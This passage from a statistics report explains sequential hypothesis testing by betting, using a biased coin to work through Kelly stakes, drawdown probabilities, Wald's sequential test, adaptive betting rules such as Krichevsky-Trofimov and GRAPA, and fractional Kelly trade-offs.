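The bettor can also lose most of her wealth without a long losing run. The sequence tail, tail, head, tail, tail leaves her with 3/32, less than she would have after three straight tails. She needs to know the probability that her wealth ever falls to a given level, through any sequence of outcomes.

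### The chance of a deep fall

Consider the reciprocal of her wealth, 1/W. A head multiplies it by 2/3 and a tail multiplies it by 2. Under the alternative, the expected multiplier is

0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.

So when the alternative is true, 1/W is itself the wealth of someone playing a fair game. This person is testing the claim that heads has probability 0.75, and bets on the fair coin instead. By Ville's inequality, the opponent's wealth ever reaches 1/x with probability at most x. But it reaches 1/x exactly when the Kelly bettor's wealth falls to x. This gives the drawdown law for full Kelly betting:

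P(wealth ever falls to x or below) ≤ x.

The law holds well beyond coin tosses because there is a limit on how far any rival can get ahead of the Kelly bettor. A rival who never bets keeps a wealth of 1, so she is c times as rich as the Kelly bettor exactly when the Kelly bettor's wealth has fallen to 1/c. Under the alternative, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/c. The same argument covers the log-optimal bets against composite nulls.

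For the coin, the true probabilities are somewhat smaller than the bounds, because a tail halves her wealth and usually takes it below the threshold rather than exactly to it. The probability that her wealth ever falls to half its starting value or less is 0.44, and the probability that it ever falls to 1/8 or less is about 0.10. Tails on the first three tosses account for only 1.6 percentage points of that 10%.

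Thorp reaches a similar law by treating log wealth as a continuous random motion. If log wealth grows by m per bet on average, with variance s², the probability of ever falling to a fraction x is approximately

x^(2m/s²).

For a coin with heads probability 0.51 and the Kelly stake of 0.02, the exponent is 1.0002, so the probability of a fall to a fraction x of starting wealth is almost exactly x. For a coin with heads probability 0.75, the exponent is 1.16, which gives a probability of 0.45 for a fall to 1/2 and 0.09 for a fall to 1/8, both close to the exact values. In the limit of very small, frequent bets, wealth changes without jumps and the probability is exactly x.

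Half of all Kelly bettors in the continuous game therefore lose half their money at some point, even though the odds are in their favour. Thorp found that most cautious gamblers and investors who used the Kelly bet were uncomfortable with how often their capital shrank. In 1994 he tested a sports betting system, starting with $50,000, and made $123,000 in 101 days. He was never more than a few thousand dollars behind. At full Kelly stakes, the continuous law gives a 0.8 probability that his capital would fall to $40,000 at some point, but he staked less because he had estimated his edge conservatively.

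Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) prove a more general bound in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*. If a bet's multiplier raised to the power −λ has an expected value of at most 1, then the probability that wealth ever falls below x is at most x^λ. The coin bettor's Kelly stake meets this condition with λ = 1, and smaller stakes allow a larger λ.

Investors often measure losses from the highest wealth reached so far instead of from the start, and by that measure Kelly betting looks much worse. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) considers a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99, for which the Kelly stake is 98% of wealth. One tail takes almost everything, and the probability of at least one tail in 252 tosses is 92%. This would alarm an investor, but it hardly matters in a test of whether the coin is fair. The first five tosses are all heads with probability 0.95, which is enough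 to take the bettor past the rejection threshold of 20. A rejection stands whatever she loses afterwards, so only losses that come before it can delay it.

### Why the order of results matters

With a constant stake, final wealth depends on the numbers of heads and tails but not on their order, so three tails at the start reduce it exactly as much as three at the end. The same can be true when the stake changes. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, study tests in which a computer repeatedly reshuffles a dataset, and a gambler bets each time on whether the reshuffled data will give a smaller test statistic than the original. In one of their strategies, both the odds and the stakes change with the results so far, yet the gambler's wealth depends only on how many bets she has lost.

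For the same numbers of heads and tails, an early losing run makes rejection less likely, because the test rejects if the bettor's wealth passes 20 at any point. For example, 15 heads and five tails leave her with 13.7 after 20 tosses, whatever their order. If the heads come first, she has 25.6 after eight tosses and has already rejected. If the tails come first, her wealth falls to 1/32 and climbs back only to 13.7 by the last toss, so she never rejects. Her wealth passes 20 at some point in 43% of the 15,504 possible orders, but in only 14% of those that begin with three tails.

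Early losses can also make people give up. Cook and Flaherty simulated a test with a late effect, in which the coin is fair for ten tosses and then lands heads with probability 0.75 for another ten. The Kelly bettor had a power of 0.09. In the worst 1% of the tests that failed to reject, final wealth averaged 0.002, and even an unbroken run of heads would take 12 tosses to bring it back to 0.25. Cook and Flaherty remark that an investigator in this position may abandon the experiment. With a coin that is biased from the start, a bettor who quits as soon as her wealth has halved will miss 44% of true effects, however many more tosses she could have made. If the same losses come later, she has often already rejected the null hypothesis.

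### Low wealth as evidence for the null

The discussion so far assumes that the coin is biased, so it treats the losing run as bad luck. An investigator who doesn't know which hypothesis is true should treat the run as evidence that the coin is fair. Three tails have probability 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1/64 if it is biased, so they are eight times as probable under the null. Her wealth of 1/8 is the probability under the alternative divided by the probability under the null. If she first thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now give the alternative a probability of 1/9.

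Wald (1945) built the sequential probability ratio test on this idea in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The investigator chooses a lower boundary A below 1 and an upper boundary B above 1, and keeps sampling while the likelihood ratio lies between them. She rejects the null if the ratio reaches B and accepts it if the ratio falls to A. In betting terms, she quits when her wealth falls to A, and by quitting she accepts the null.

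The lower boundary limits how often she misses a true effect. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a short proof. Take any sequence of results on which the test stops at the lower boundary. Its probability under the alternative is its probability under the null multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is at most A. Adding up all such sequences gives

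P(accept the null | alternative) ≤ A × P(accept the null | null) ≤ A.

This is the drawdown law stated as a guarantee about the test. With boundaries at 1/20 and 20, the investigator wrongly accepts the null at most 5% of the time and wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.

In return, she no longer risks tossing a fair coin forever. When the coin is fair, log wealth falls by 0.144 per toss on average, so with a lower boundary of 1/20 the test ends after 26 tosses or fewer on average. Without a lower boundary, at least 95% of tests of a fair coin would never end. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Wang (2026) shows that when the two permitted error rates are equal, Wald's test reduces the average sample size by between 36% and 75% compared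 with a fixed-sample test. This result is for a continuous version of the problem, in which the data form a Brownian motion with unknown drift.

Stopping at the lower boundary does not raise a betting test's type I error rate, since a bettor who quits cannot reject. Fischer and Ramdas suggest stopping when wealth drops below α. Rejection would then require wealth to grow by a factor of more than 1/α², which has a probability below α² under the null, or 0.0025 at level 0.05. Stopping there usually reduces power only slightly, as their simulations confirmed. In the 20-toss coin test it does not reduce power, because wealth cannot fall below 0.05 before the fifth tail, and by then rejection is no longer possible.

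Stopping a hopeless trial matters most in medicine, where continuing means giving more patients a treatment that probably doesn't work. Kojima (2026), in *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*, applies the two boundaries to small cancer trials. The null is that the response rate is no higher than an unacceptable rate p₀, and the alternative is a worthwhile rate p₁. The trial stops for futility when wealth falls to β or below. If the true rate is p₁ or higher, this happens with probability at most β. Doctors can write the rule as a table of counts before the trial starts. For the coin, with β = 0.1, the test would stop after no heads in four tosses, four or fewer in ten, or seven or fewer in fifteen.

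Kojima also adjusts both boundaries to a planned schedule of looks. In his simulations, this version stayed within the permitted false-rejection rate, had similar power to existing designs, and needed the fewest patients on average. The guarantee no longer covers unplanned looks.

On Wald's reading, low wealth favours the null, but only in comparison with the alternative behind the bets. Suppose a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes 80% of her wealth on heads each time, which is the Kelly bet for a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads. If 100 tosses give 70 heads, her wealth falls below 0.001, although the coin is plainly biased. Staking half her wealth each time would have brought her nearly 2,000. Her losses are strong evidence against a 0.9 chance of heads, but they give no reason to believe that the coin is fair.

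One solution is to place a second, separate bet. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a trial that compares a treatment with a control. Alongside the usual bet against "no benefit", the investigators bet against the claim that the treatment raises the success rate by at least the smallest amount that would matter to patients. They stop for futility only if this second bet makes enough money.

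### When to abandon a test

Whether the bettor should quit after three tails depends on how plausible the alternative was initially, how many tosses remain and what they cost. Suppose she thought the two hypotheses equally likely and has a budget of 20 tosses. At the start, the test had a 27% chance of ending in rejection, including the small chance of a false rejection. After three tails, that chance is 0.8%. Unless tosses cost almost nothing, she should use the other 17 for something else.

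If she can toss as often as she likes and has strong independent grounds for the alternative, she has a much better case for continuing. Quitting at 1/8 would save tosses on fair coins but would also miss about 10% of biased ones, which is too many if she wants a power of 0.95. Under Wald's bound, she should continue until 1/20.

Even if the bettor is certain that the alternative is true, continuing the test isn't always justified. The MIT notes treat each observation as a cost to be weighed against the loss from a wrong decision, and money already spent doesn't count. Suppose a rejection is worth the cost of 28 tosses to her. Starting the test made sense because she expected to need at most 26. After three tails, she expects to need at least 39 more, so continuing until she rejects would cost more, on average, than the rejection is worth.

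## Betting without knowing the alternative

So far the bettor has known that a biased coin would land heads with probability 0.75. Investigators usually suspect an effect but have to guess its size. A bad guess leaves the false-rejection guarantee intact, but it can keep the test from rejecting a false null.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the coin really lands heads with probability 0.6 and the bettor still stakes half her wealth on each toss. Her growth rate is

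0.6 × log(3/2) + 0.4 × log(1/2) = −0.034 per toss,

so her wealth tends to zero although the null is false. The right stake is 0.2, which would grow at 0.020 per toss. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, the wrong stake leaves her with 0.033 and the right one would have brought her 7.5.

A wrong guess does worse damage than bad luck. A bettor with the right alternative who opens with three tails will still reject eventually if she can keep tossing. More tosses do not help a bettor whose growth rate is negative. Her only hope is a lucky run near the start, and the size of that hope can be worked out from the power r of her wealth that makes the game fair under the true coin:

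0.6 × (3/2)^r + 0.4 × (1/2)^r = 1, which gives r ≈ 0.239.

The expected value of wealth^r then stays at 1. Her wealth is between 20 and 30 if she rejects and tends to zero if she never does. The probability that she ever rejects is therefore between 30^(−r) and 20^(−r), or 0.44 and 0.49, so more than half of such tests never reject.

A stake of one half breaks even when q log(3/2) = (1 − q) log 2, which gives q = log 2/log 3 = 0.631. If heads is less likely than that, her wealth shrinks. More generally, a bettor who bets on an alternative Q′ when the truth is Q has the growth rate

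KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q′).

The bettor makes money in the long run only if the truth is closer to her alternative than to the null, as measured by divergence. For the 0.6 coin, the divergence is 0.020 from the null and 0.054 from her alternative, so she loses money.

There is also a rule of thumb for stakes. When f is small, log(1 + f) is about f − f²/2 and log(1 − f) is about −f − f²/2, so the growth rate is roughly

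(2q − 1)f − f²/2.

This peaks at the Kelly stake, 2q − 1, and returns to zero at twice that stake, so a bettor who stakes more than double the Kelly fraction loses money in the long run. The limit is lower when stakes are large, at 1.9 times the Kelly stake for a coin at 0.631 and 1.7 times for a coin at 0.75. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) treats the break-even stake as a critical fraction, above which ruin is eventually certain and below which wealth grows without limit. *On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) proves that this threshold exists for any favourable even-money game and argues that most gamblers stake more than this.

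Guessing too low does less harm than guessing too high. A bettor who stakes 0.2 of their wealth on heads, when heads has probability 0.75, still grows it at 0.081 per toss, compared with 0.131 at the best stake. But no fixed stake on heads works against every biased coin. A stake of 0.2 loses money over time if heads has a probability below 0.55, and any stake on heads does so if the coin favours tails. The bettor can instead adjust the stake as results come in.

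### The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule

The simplest learning bettor estimates the probability of heads from the tosses so far and places the Kelly bet for that estimate. Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed a suitable estimate in 1981, in work on data compression. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, use it as a betting rule. If the first t − 1 tosses gave h heads, the estimate for toss t is

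k = (h + 1/2)/t,

as if the bettor had already seen half a head and half a tail. The stake is 2k − 1, which equals the number of heads minus the number of tails, divided by t. A negative stake is a bet on tails. Here is the rule applied to the run of eight tosses from the start of the report:

| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | heads | heads | tails | heads | heads | heads | heads | heads |
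| Stake on heads | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Wealth | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 2.06 | 3.35 |

The bettor who staked half each time finished with 8.54. The learner bet nothing on the first toss and had just raised her stake to two thirds when the only tail came up.

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a formula for the learner's wealth after n tosses with h heads:

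2^n × Γ(h + 1/2) × Γ(n − h + 1/2)/(π × n!),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The stakes depend on the order of the results, but the final wealth depends only on the counts.

This bettor gains if the first three tosses are tails. She stakes nothing on the first toss, half her wealth on tails in the second and two thirds on tails in the third, which turns a starting wealth of 1 into 2.5. But if the coin does favour heads, she is then badly placed, because she stakes three quarters of her wealth on tails in the fourth toss. If the next three tosses are heads, her wealth falls to 0.31, whereas the bettor who always stakes half on heads would have 0.42 after the same six tosses.

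### Mixtures over stakes

Another way to learn is to divide the starting wealth among several imaginary bettors, each of whom always stakes the same fraction of her own money, and never move money between them. Suppose the starting wealth is 1 and is split equally between a cautious bettor who stakes 0.2 of her money on heads and a bold one who stakes 0.5. Together they stake 0.35 of the total on the first toss. After three tails the cautious bettor has 0.256 and the bold one 0.063, so the total is 0.32 and the combined stake has fallen to 0.26 of it. The stake falls without anyone estimating the coin's bias, because the bold bettor has lost more and so has less influence on the next bet.

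The total is always at least half of what the better stake would have earned alone. This loss does not compound, so if the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the mixture still grows at 0.020 per toss in the long run.

The first stake, 0.35, is the Kelly stake for a heads probability of 0.675, the average of the two probabilities behind the bets. *Why Markets are Inefficient* also recommends using the average when a gambler's chance of winning varies at random from one bet to the next. But when a coin's bias is unknown and constant, early tosses give information about later ones, so the stake should change as results come in.

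In 1991 Thomas Cover extended the idea to all fixed stakes at once, in what he called the universal portfolio. Let W(f) be the wealth that a constant stake f would have earned so far, and let F be the distribution of the starting money over stakes. The next stake is the average of all stakes, weighted by the money behind each:

∫ f W(f) dF(f) / ∫ W(f) dF(f).

A common choice for F is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which puts extra weight near both ends of the range. If the fixed-stake bettors can bet on either side of the coin, the mixture is the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, as *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) explains. If they can bet only on heads, with stakes from 0 to 1, the combined stake starts at one half. Three tails in a row reduce it first to a quarter, then to a sixth and then to an eighth, and the wealth after the third is 0.31.

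### GRAPA, and why bettors clip their stakes

For a coin it is enough to estimate one probability. For observations that can take any value between 0 and 1, the best bet depends on the whole distribution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas propose a rule they call GRAPA, for "growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative". In the notation used earlier, where each observation X multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(X − m), the bettor chooses the λ that would have earned the most on the observations so far. To find it, she sets the slope of past log wealth to zero:

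average of (X − m)/(1 + λ(X − m)) = 0.

A computer has to solve this equation numerically before every bet, which can be slow. For small y, 1/(1 + y) is close to 1 − y, and this replacement gives the approximate version, aGRAPA:

λ = (μ̂ − m)/(σ̂² + (μ̂ − m)²),

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the past observations. The bet is larger when the past mean is far from m and when the observations vary little. A laptop needed about a third of a second to run the approximate rule against 1,000 candidate means on 1,000 observations.

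Against a fair coin, the bettor in both versions stakes a fraction of her money equal to the number of heads minus the number of tails, divided by the number of tosses so far. This is the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule without the imaginary half head and half tail. Without them, if she skips the first toss and it lands heads, her estimate is 1 and she stakes everything on heads. In the eight-toss run above, she doubles her money on the second toss and loses it all on the third, although the coin lands heads seven times out of eight. She goes broke with probability 1 on any coin that can land both ways, because she stakes everything on each toss until the result first changes.

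Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore clip λ to the range from −c/(1 − m) to c/m, with c = 1/2 or 3/4 as reasonable defaults. For the fair coin, c is the largest fraction of wealth the bettor may stake. The table compares several bettors after the first three tosses land tails.

| Bettor | Wealth | Next stake |
|---|---|---|
| Always half on heads | 0.125 | 0.5 on heads |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov | 2.5 | 0.75 on tails |
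| GRAPA clipped at 1/2, skipping the first toss | 2.25 | 0.5 on tails |
| The same, but never betting on tails | 1 | nothing |
| Universal portfolio on heads only | 0.31 | 0.125 on heads |

The bettor who never bets on tails has lost nothing, but she does not bet until heads outnumber tails. If the coin does favour heads, she will miss the profit on at least four of them.

Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, argue that betting everything is sometimes reasonable. Their example is a gamble that nearly always wins one unit per unit staked but loses 100 with a tiny probability ε. A Kelly bettor who knows the true distribution can never stake more than 1% of her wealth, however small ε is. A bettor who works from data will probably have seen only wins. With ε = 0.001, the chance that 50 observations include a loss is about 5%. If she has seen only wins,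 her estimated Kelly bet is to stake everything, which Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner find closer to common sense. A gambler may accept that risk, but the bet is not allowed in a test, because one loss would take her wealth far below zero and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

Clipping the stake can also slow the growth of wealth. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, note that many published tests never stake more than half of current wealth. These tests use an algorithm called the online Newton step, which adjusts the stake after each observation according to the slope of log wealth. After a loss at stake f, the slope has size 1/(1 − f), which grows without bound as f approaches 1, and the limit keeps it bounded. The limit does not reduce the best possible growth rate if the best stake is below one half. But for a coin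 with heads probability 0.9, the best stake is 0.8, and a limit of one half lowers the best growth rate from 0.368 to 0.296. Waudby-Smith and colleagues likewise warn that tests based on the online Newton step can have a growth rate below the best possible.

Chen and Wang replace the limit with a penalty of −log(1 − f) − log(1 + f), which becomes infinite at an all-in bet on either side. The stake can come as close to 1 as the data justify without reaching it. With their tuning parameter set to 1, a bettor stakes 41% of the current wealth on tails after one tail and 66% after three. They prove that under certain conditions this method rejects sooner on average than the online Newton step.

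### The price of learning

The usual measure of what a learner loses through ignorance is her regret. After n observations, it is the log wealth of the best constant stake, chosen in hindsight, minus her own log wealth. For the universal portfolio with Beta(1/2, 1/2) weights, Cover and Ordentlich proved that

regret ≤ log(n + 1)/2 + log 2

for every sequence of results with n of at least 2. The bound involves no probabilities, so it holds even if an opponent picks the results. At n = 100 it is about 3.0, which means that the learner has at least a twentieth of the wealth of the best constant stake. That factor of 20 is as large as the rejection threshold itself, so in the worst case the learner needs twice as much log evidence as somebody who guessed the best stake at the start.

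In most cases she loses somewhat less. For the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, the factor is close to √(πn/2) unless nearly all the tosses land the same way. At n = 100, it is 12.6. The next table shows the wealth of three bettors when exactly 60% of tosses are heads.

| Tosses | Always 0.5 (wrong guess) | Always 0.2 (right guess) | Krichevsky-Trofimov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.033 | 7.5 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 56 | 3.2 |
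| 400 | 0.000001 | 3,150 | 125 |

If heads arrive at exactly this rate, the learner reaches 20 after about 300 tosses, compared with about 150 for the bettor who guessed right. With 75% heads she needs 39 tosses instead of 23. Learning gives up a lot of growth in a short test, so an investigator who is limited to 20 tosses and has a good guess should use it. The bound on regret per toss approaches zero as the test gets longer, falling from 0.03 at n = 100 to 0.0005 at n = 10,000. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that any learner whose regret grows more slowly than n achieves the best growth rate in their class of games, whichever alternative is true.

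The investigator cannot avoid this loss by reporting the hindsight wealth, because its stake is chosen using the results it is supposed to predict. On a fair coin, the best hindsight wealth eventually passes 20 with probability 1, so a test that rejects at 20 would eventually reject a true null hypothesis, just as repeated looks at a p-value do.

### Bankruptcy under a true null

When the coin is fair, these learners' estimates approach 0.5 and their stakes shrink towards zero, but their wealth still goes to zero. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, prove that this happens with probability 1 for the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, GRAPA, aGRAPA and the usual continuous mixtures, under any true null in which the observations vary at all.

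Their main tool is a criterion based on the squares of the stakes. For the coin, let f₁, f₂, … be the fractions the bettor stakes, and suppose she never loses an all-in bet. Under the null, her wealth tends to zero if

f₁² + f₂² + f₃² + …

is infinite, and settles at some positive amount if the sum is finite.

The proof compares log wealth with a simpler process S, the running total of f × x, where x is +1 for a toss she wins and −1 for one she loses. Under the null, S is a fair game in which each toss adds variance f².

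If the sum of squares is finite, the total variance is finite and S converges to a finite value. The stakes eventually stay below one half, where log(1 + y) is at least y − y². From then on, log wealth can lose at most the sum of squares relative to S, so log wealth stays finite and wealth stays positive.

Now suppose the sum is infinite. Then S does not converge, and a martingale with bounded steps that does not converge must reach arbitrarily low values. Since log(1 + y) is at most y, wealth is at most e^S, so it comes arbitrarily close to zero. Wealth under the null is also a nonnegative martingale, so it always converges, and its limit must be zero.

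A constant stake has an infinite sum of squares. For the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, the stake at toss t is the lead of heads over tails divided by t. On a fair coin the lead is typically of size √t, so the squared stake is typically about 1/t, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has an infinite sum. This is not yet a proof, because the lead also keeps returning to zero. The law of the iterated logarithm does not help, because it describes the largest leads, and those could be too rare to make the sum infinite.

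Wang and colleagues close this gap with a short argument. For any ε > 0, they choose a small δ > 0 so that the squared stake at each late toss t is at least δ/t with probability at least 1 − ε. If the sum of squared stakes were finite, the share of tosses meeting this bound would shrink to zero. But the expected share is at least about 1 − ε, so by Markov's inequality the share is below one half with probability at most about 2ε. The sum is therefore finite with probability at most about 2ε, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability is zero.

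Learners lose their money slowly, however. After 100 tosses of a fair coin with 50 heads, the Krichevsky-Trofimov bettor has 0.080 of her starting wealth, and after 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads she has 0.008. A bettor who always stakes half her wealth has less than a millionth left after the first 100. The learner's wealth falls roughly as 1/√n, whereas the constant bettor's falls exponentially.

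The result also shows that regret cannot stay bounded under a true null. Wang and colleagues prove that twice the best hindsight log wealth approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. After many fair tosses, the median of the best hindsight wealth therefore stays near 1.26, while the learner's wealth goes to zero.

A bettor can avoid bankruptcy by reducing her stakes fast enough. If she stakes 1/t on heads from the second toss onwards, the sum of her squared stakes is finite and she always keeps something. But with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, her wealth grows only about as fast as √n, not exponentially. A mixture also avoids bankruptcy if it keeps some cash unbet, though Wang and colleagues show that betting that cash as well would make more money under the alternative. They leave open whether every good strategy must go bankrupt when the null is true.

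### Reading a low wealth

Wealth can fall because the coin is fair or because the bettor guessed the wrong bias, so an analyst who doesn't know the truth should ask for the counts as well as the wealth. At a constant stake of one half, a wealth of 0.033 after 100 tosses means there were 60 heads, whereas 50 heads would have left less than a millionth.

The analyst may use the counts to choose a better stake for future tosses, but she may not recalculate her wealth as if she had bet that stake on past ones. If she switches to 0.2, she must still multiply her wealth by about 600 to reach 20. If the coin's true probability is 0.6, that takes at least 318 further tosses on average, compared with 149 for a new test that starts with the right stake.

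A learner's low wealth is more informative because her wealth grows without limit on any biased coin and shrinks toward zero on a fair one. But this difference can take a very long time to appear. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.51. If 2,500 tosses give 1,275 heads, the Krichevsky-Trofimov bettor's wealth is 0.026. With 1,250 heads, the average for a fair coin, it is 0.016. If the 51% rate continues, she needs about 26,600 tosses in total to get back to her starting wealth of 1 and about 42,800 to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

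The drawdown law limits the chance of a deep fall in wealth when the alternative is true. For the Krichevsky-Trofimov bettor, it holds only on average over coins whose heads probability is drawn from the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Most of these coins are far from fair, and she detects their bias quickly. A wealth of 0.026 is strong evidence against a bias that large, but her wealth routinely falls that low when the heads probability is 0.51.

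## Smaller bets and limits on drawdown

A bettor who worries about losing runs, or about having guessed the wrong bias, can stake less than the Kelly bet. Under the usual rule, fractional Kelly, she stakes a fixed fraction c of the Kelly bet, such as one half, in every round. Her wealth then grows more slowly, but the risk of a deep fall shrinks much faster than the growth does.

### The trade-off when bets are small

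Thorp works out the trade-off for a game of many tiny bets, in which wealth moves almost continuously. Suppose one unit at stake earns μ per unit of time on average, with variance σ². If the bettor always keeps a fraction f of her wealth at stake, her log wealth grows at the rate

g = μf − σ²f²/2

and has variance v = σ²f² per unit of time. The term σ²f²/2 is the cost of fluctuation: a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves only 99% of the starting amount. Growth peaks at the Kelly stake, f* = μ/σ², where it equals μ²/(2σ²). Putting f = cf* gives

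growth = (μ²/σ²)(c − c²/2) = c(2 − c) × the maximum.

Half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth. The growth curve is flat near its peak, so a bettor who stakes 90% of the Kelly bet loses only 1% of the growth.

For the risk, recall that wealth in such a game ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value with probability x^(2g/v). Substituting f = cf* gives 2g/v = 2/c − 1, so

P(wealth ever falls to x) = x^(2/c − 1).

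With c = 1 this is the full-Kelly drawdown law. With c = 1/2 it is x³, so the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth drops from 1/2 to 1/8. Thorp also gives the chance of doubling one's money before halving it, which is 2/3 at full Kelly and 8/9 at half Kelly. In his experience, and by the accounts of many blackjack players, most people gladly give up a quarter of their growth for this lower risk.

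### Half Kelly on the running coin

For the coin with heads probability 0.75, half Kelly means staking a quarter of one's wealth on heads at each toss. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1.25 and tails multiplies it by 0.75. Compared with full Kelly, the growth rate falls from 0.131 to 0.095 per toss, but three tails at the start leave 0.42 of the initial wealth instead of 0.125.

The coin's bets are too large for the continuous law to be exact. The exact exponent is the positive λ that solves

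0.75 × (1 + f)^(−λ) + 0.25 × (1 − f)^(−λ) = 1,

and the probability of ever falling to x is then at most x^λ. At half Kelly λ is 3.25, slightly better than the continuous value of 3. The table gives the results for four fractions, with the power of a test limited to 20 tosses.

| Fraction of Kelly bet | Stake | Growth per toss | Tosses to reach 20 at this rate | Wealth after three tails | Bound on ever falling to 1/2 | Bound on ever falling to 1/8 | Power in 20 tosses |
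|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.131 | 23 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| 3/4 | 0.375 | 0.121 | 25 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.026 | 0.46 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 31 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.055 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.005 | below 0.000001 | 0 |

The last column shows that half Kelly does not rescue a short test. In 20 tosses, the half-Kelly bettor can reject only with 14 heads and no tails, 15 heads and one tail, or 17 heads and two tails. After three opening tails she has more than three times as much money as the Kelly bettor, but 17 heads in a row would bring her only to 18.7, which is too little to reject. The Kelly bettor still has a 7% chance of rejecting within the 20 tosses. Without a limit on tosses, the expected wait from this point is at least 40 more tosses for the half-Kelly bettor and at least 39 for the Kelly bettor.

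The money she saved is useful only if she bets more of it later. Suppose she stakes a quarter of her wealth on each of the first three tosses and half on every toss after that. If the first three land tails, her chance of rejecting in the remaining 17 is 0.25, compared with 0.07 if she had bet full Kelly from the start. Her power over the whole test is 0.53, the same to two decimal places as with full Kelly. The match is partly luck, because it depends on where the possible wealth levels fall relative to the threshold of 20, but it suggests that a few cautious opening bets can have little effect on power, even though betting cautiously on all 20 tosses reduces it noticeably.

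Half Kelly does better in long tests, because its results vary less. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, use the same coin to compare growth with the variance of log wealth per toss, which is

q(1 − q) × (log((1 + f)/(1 − f)))²

for heads probability q. Halving the stake reduces this variance from 0.226 to 0.049, a fall of 78%, and costs 27% of the growth. The time needed to reach a distant target also becomes more predictable. By their large-target formula, the waiting time for a wealth of 20 has a standard deviation of about 17 tosses at full Kelly and 13 at half Kelly. The slower bettor is therefore less likely to be very late. Thorp's continuous formula for reaching a goal within a set number of bets puts the break-even point at roughly 55 tosses, where both bettors have a power of about 0.94. With a smaller budget full Kelly rejects more often, and with a larger one half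 Kelly does.

Hakobyan and Lototsky suggest choosing the stake that maximises growth minus γ times the variance, where γ measures dislike of risk. Any positive γ gives a stake smaller than Kelly's. For this coin, γ = 1 gives a stake of 0.2, with 38% less growth and 86% less variance than the Kelly stake. They also consider the ratio of growth to standard deviation, but for a coin this ratio keeps rising as the stake shrinks, so maximising it would mean not betting at all.

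With smaller stakes, a hopeless test also takes longer to recognize. On a fair coin, the Kelly bettor's wealth drifts down to 1/8 in about 14 tosses, and the half-Kelly bettor's takes about 64. If both quit at 1/8, the Kelly bettor gives up on about 10% of biased coins and the half-Kelly bettor on about 0.1%. A half-Kelly bettor who can accept missing about 10% of biased coins should quit at 1/2 instead, which takes about 21 tosses on a fair coin.

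### A margin for a wrong guess

The better argument for smaller stakes in a test is that the alternative is usually a guess. Staking c times the Kelly bet pays

c × Q/P + (1 − c) = (cQ + (1 − c)P)/P,

which is the likelihood ratio for a mixture of the alternative and the null. In other words, the half-Kelly bettor places the full Kelly bet of someone who thinks the effect is half as big. For the running coin, that person believes in a heads probability of 0.625.

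If a bettor guesses that a coin has heads probability 0.75, full Kelly stakes one half of their wealth and half Kelly stakes one quarter. If the true probability is 0.6, staking one half loses money in the long run, but staking one quarter makes wealth grow at 0.019, close to the best possible 0.020. The smaller stake makes money in the long run on any coin with heads probability above 0.563, instead of 0.631. If the guess was too low and the true probability is 0.875, wealth grows at 0.159 under half Kelly, about half the best rate.

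Thorp makes the same comparison for investors and recommends staking between half and all of the estimated Kelly bet, low enough that growth stays positive if the estimate proves too optimistic. He argues that investors tend to overestimate their edge because the search for good bets also turns up flukes. An investigator who takes her effect size from a promising pilot study runs the same risk. Hakobyan and Lototsky review two earlier results that also support smaller bets. The first is that fractional Kelly is equivalent to full Kelly applied to estimates shrunk towards a safe return. The second is that plugging estimates of normally distributed log returns into the Kelly formula makes the stakes too large on average.

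Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, give an example in which a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, a bettor thinks the probability is 0.55, and a bookmaker pays 2.71 per unit on tails. Tails is a good bet, but she expects a profit of 0.22 per unit when the true figure is 0.084. Her Kelly stake is therefore 12.8% of her wealth, which is 2.6 times the right amount. Her wealth shrinks at that stake but would grow at half of it. They also compared betting strategies on horse racing, basketball and soccer, using estimated probabilities. The formal strategies needed extra risk control in practice, and an adaptive version of fractional Kelly did well across a wide range of settings. These experiments support smaller stakes under uncertainty, but they don't show what fraction a test should use, because sports bettors face a bookmaker's margin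 that a test doesn't have.

### Risk-constrained Kelly betting

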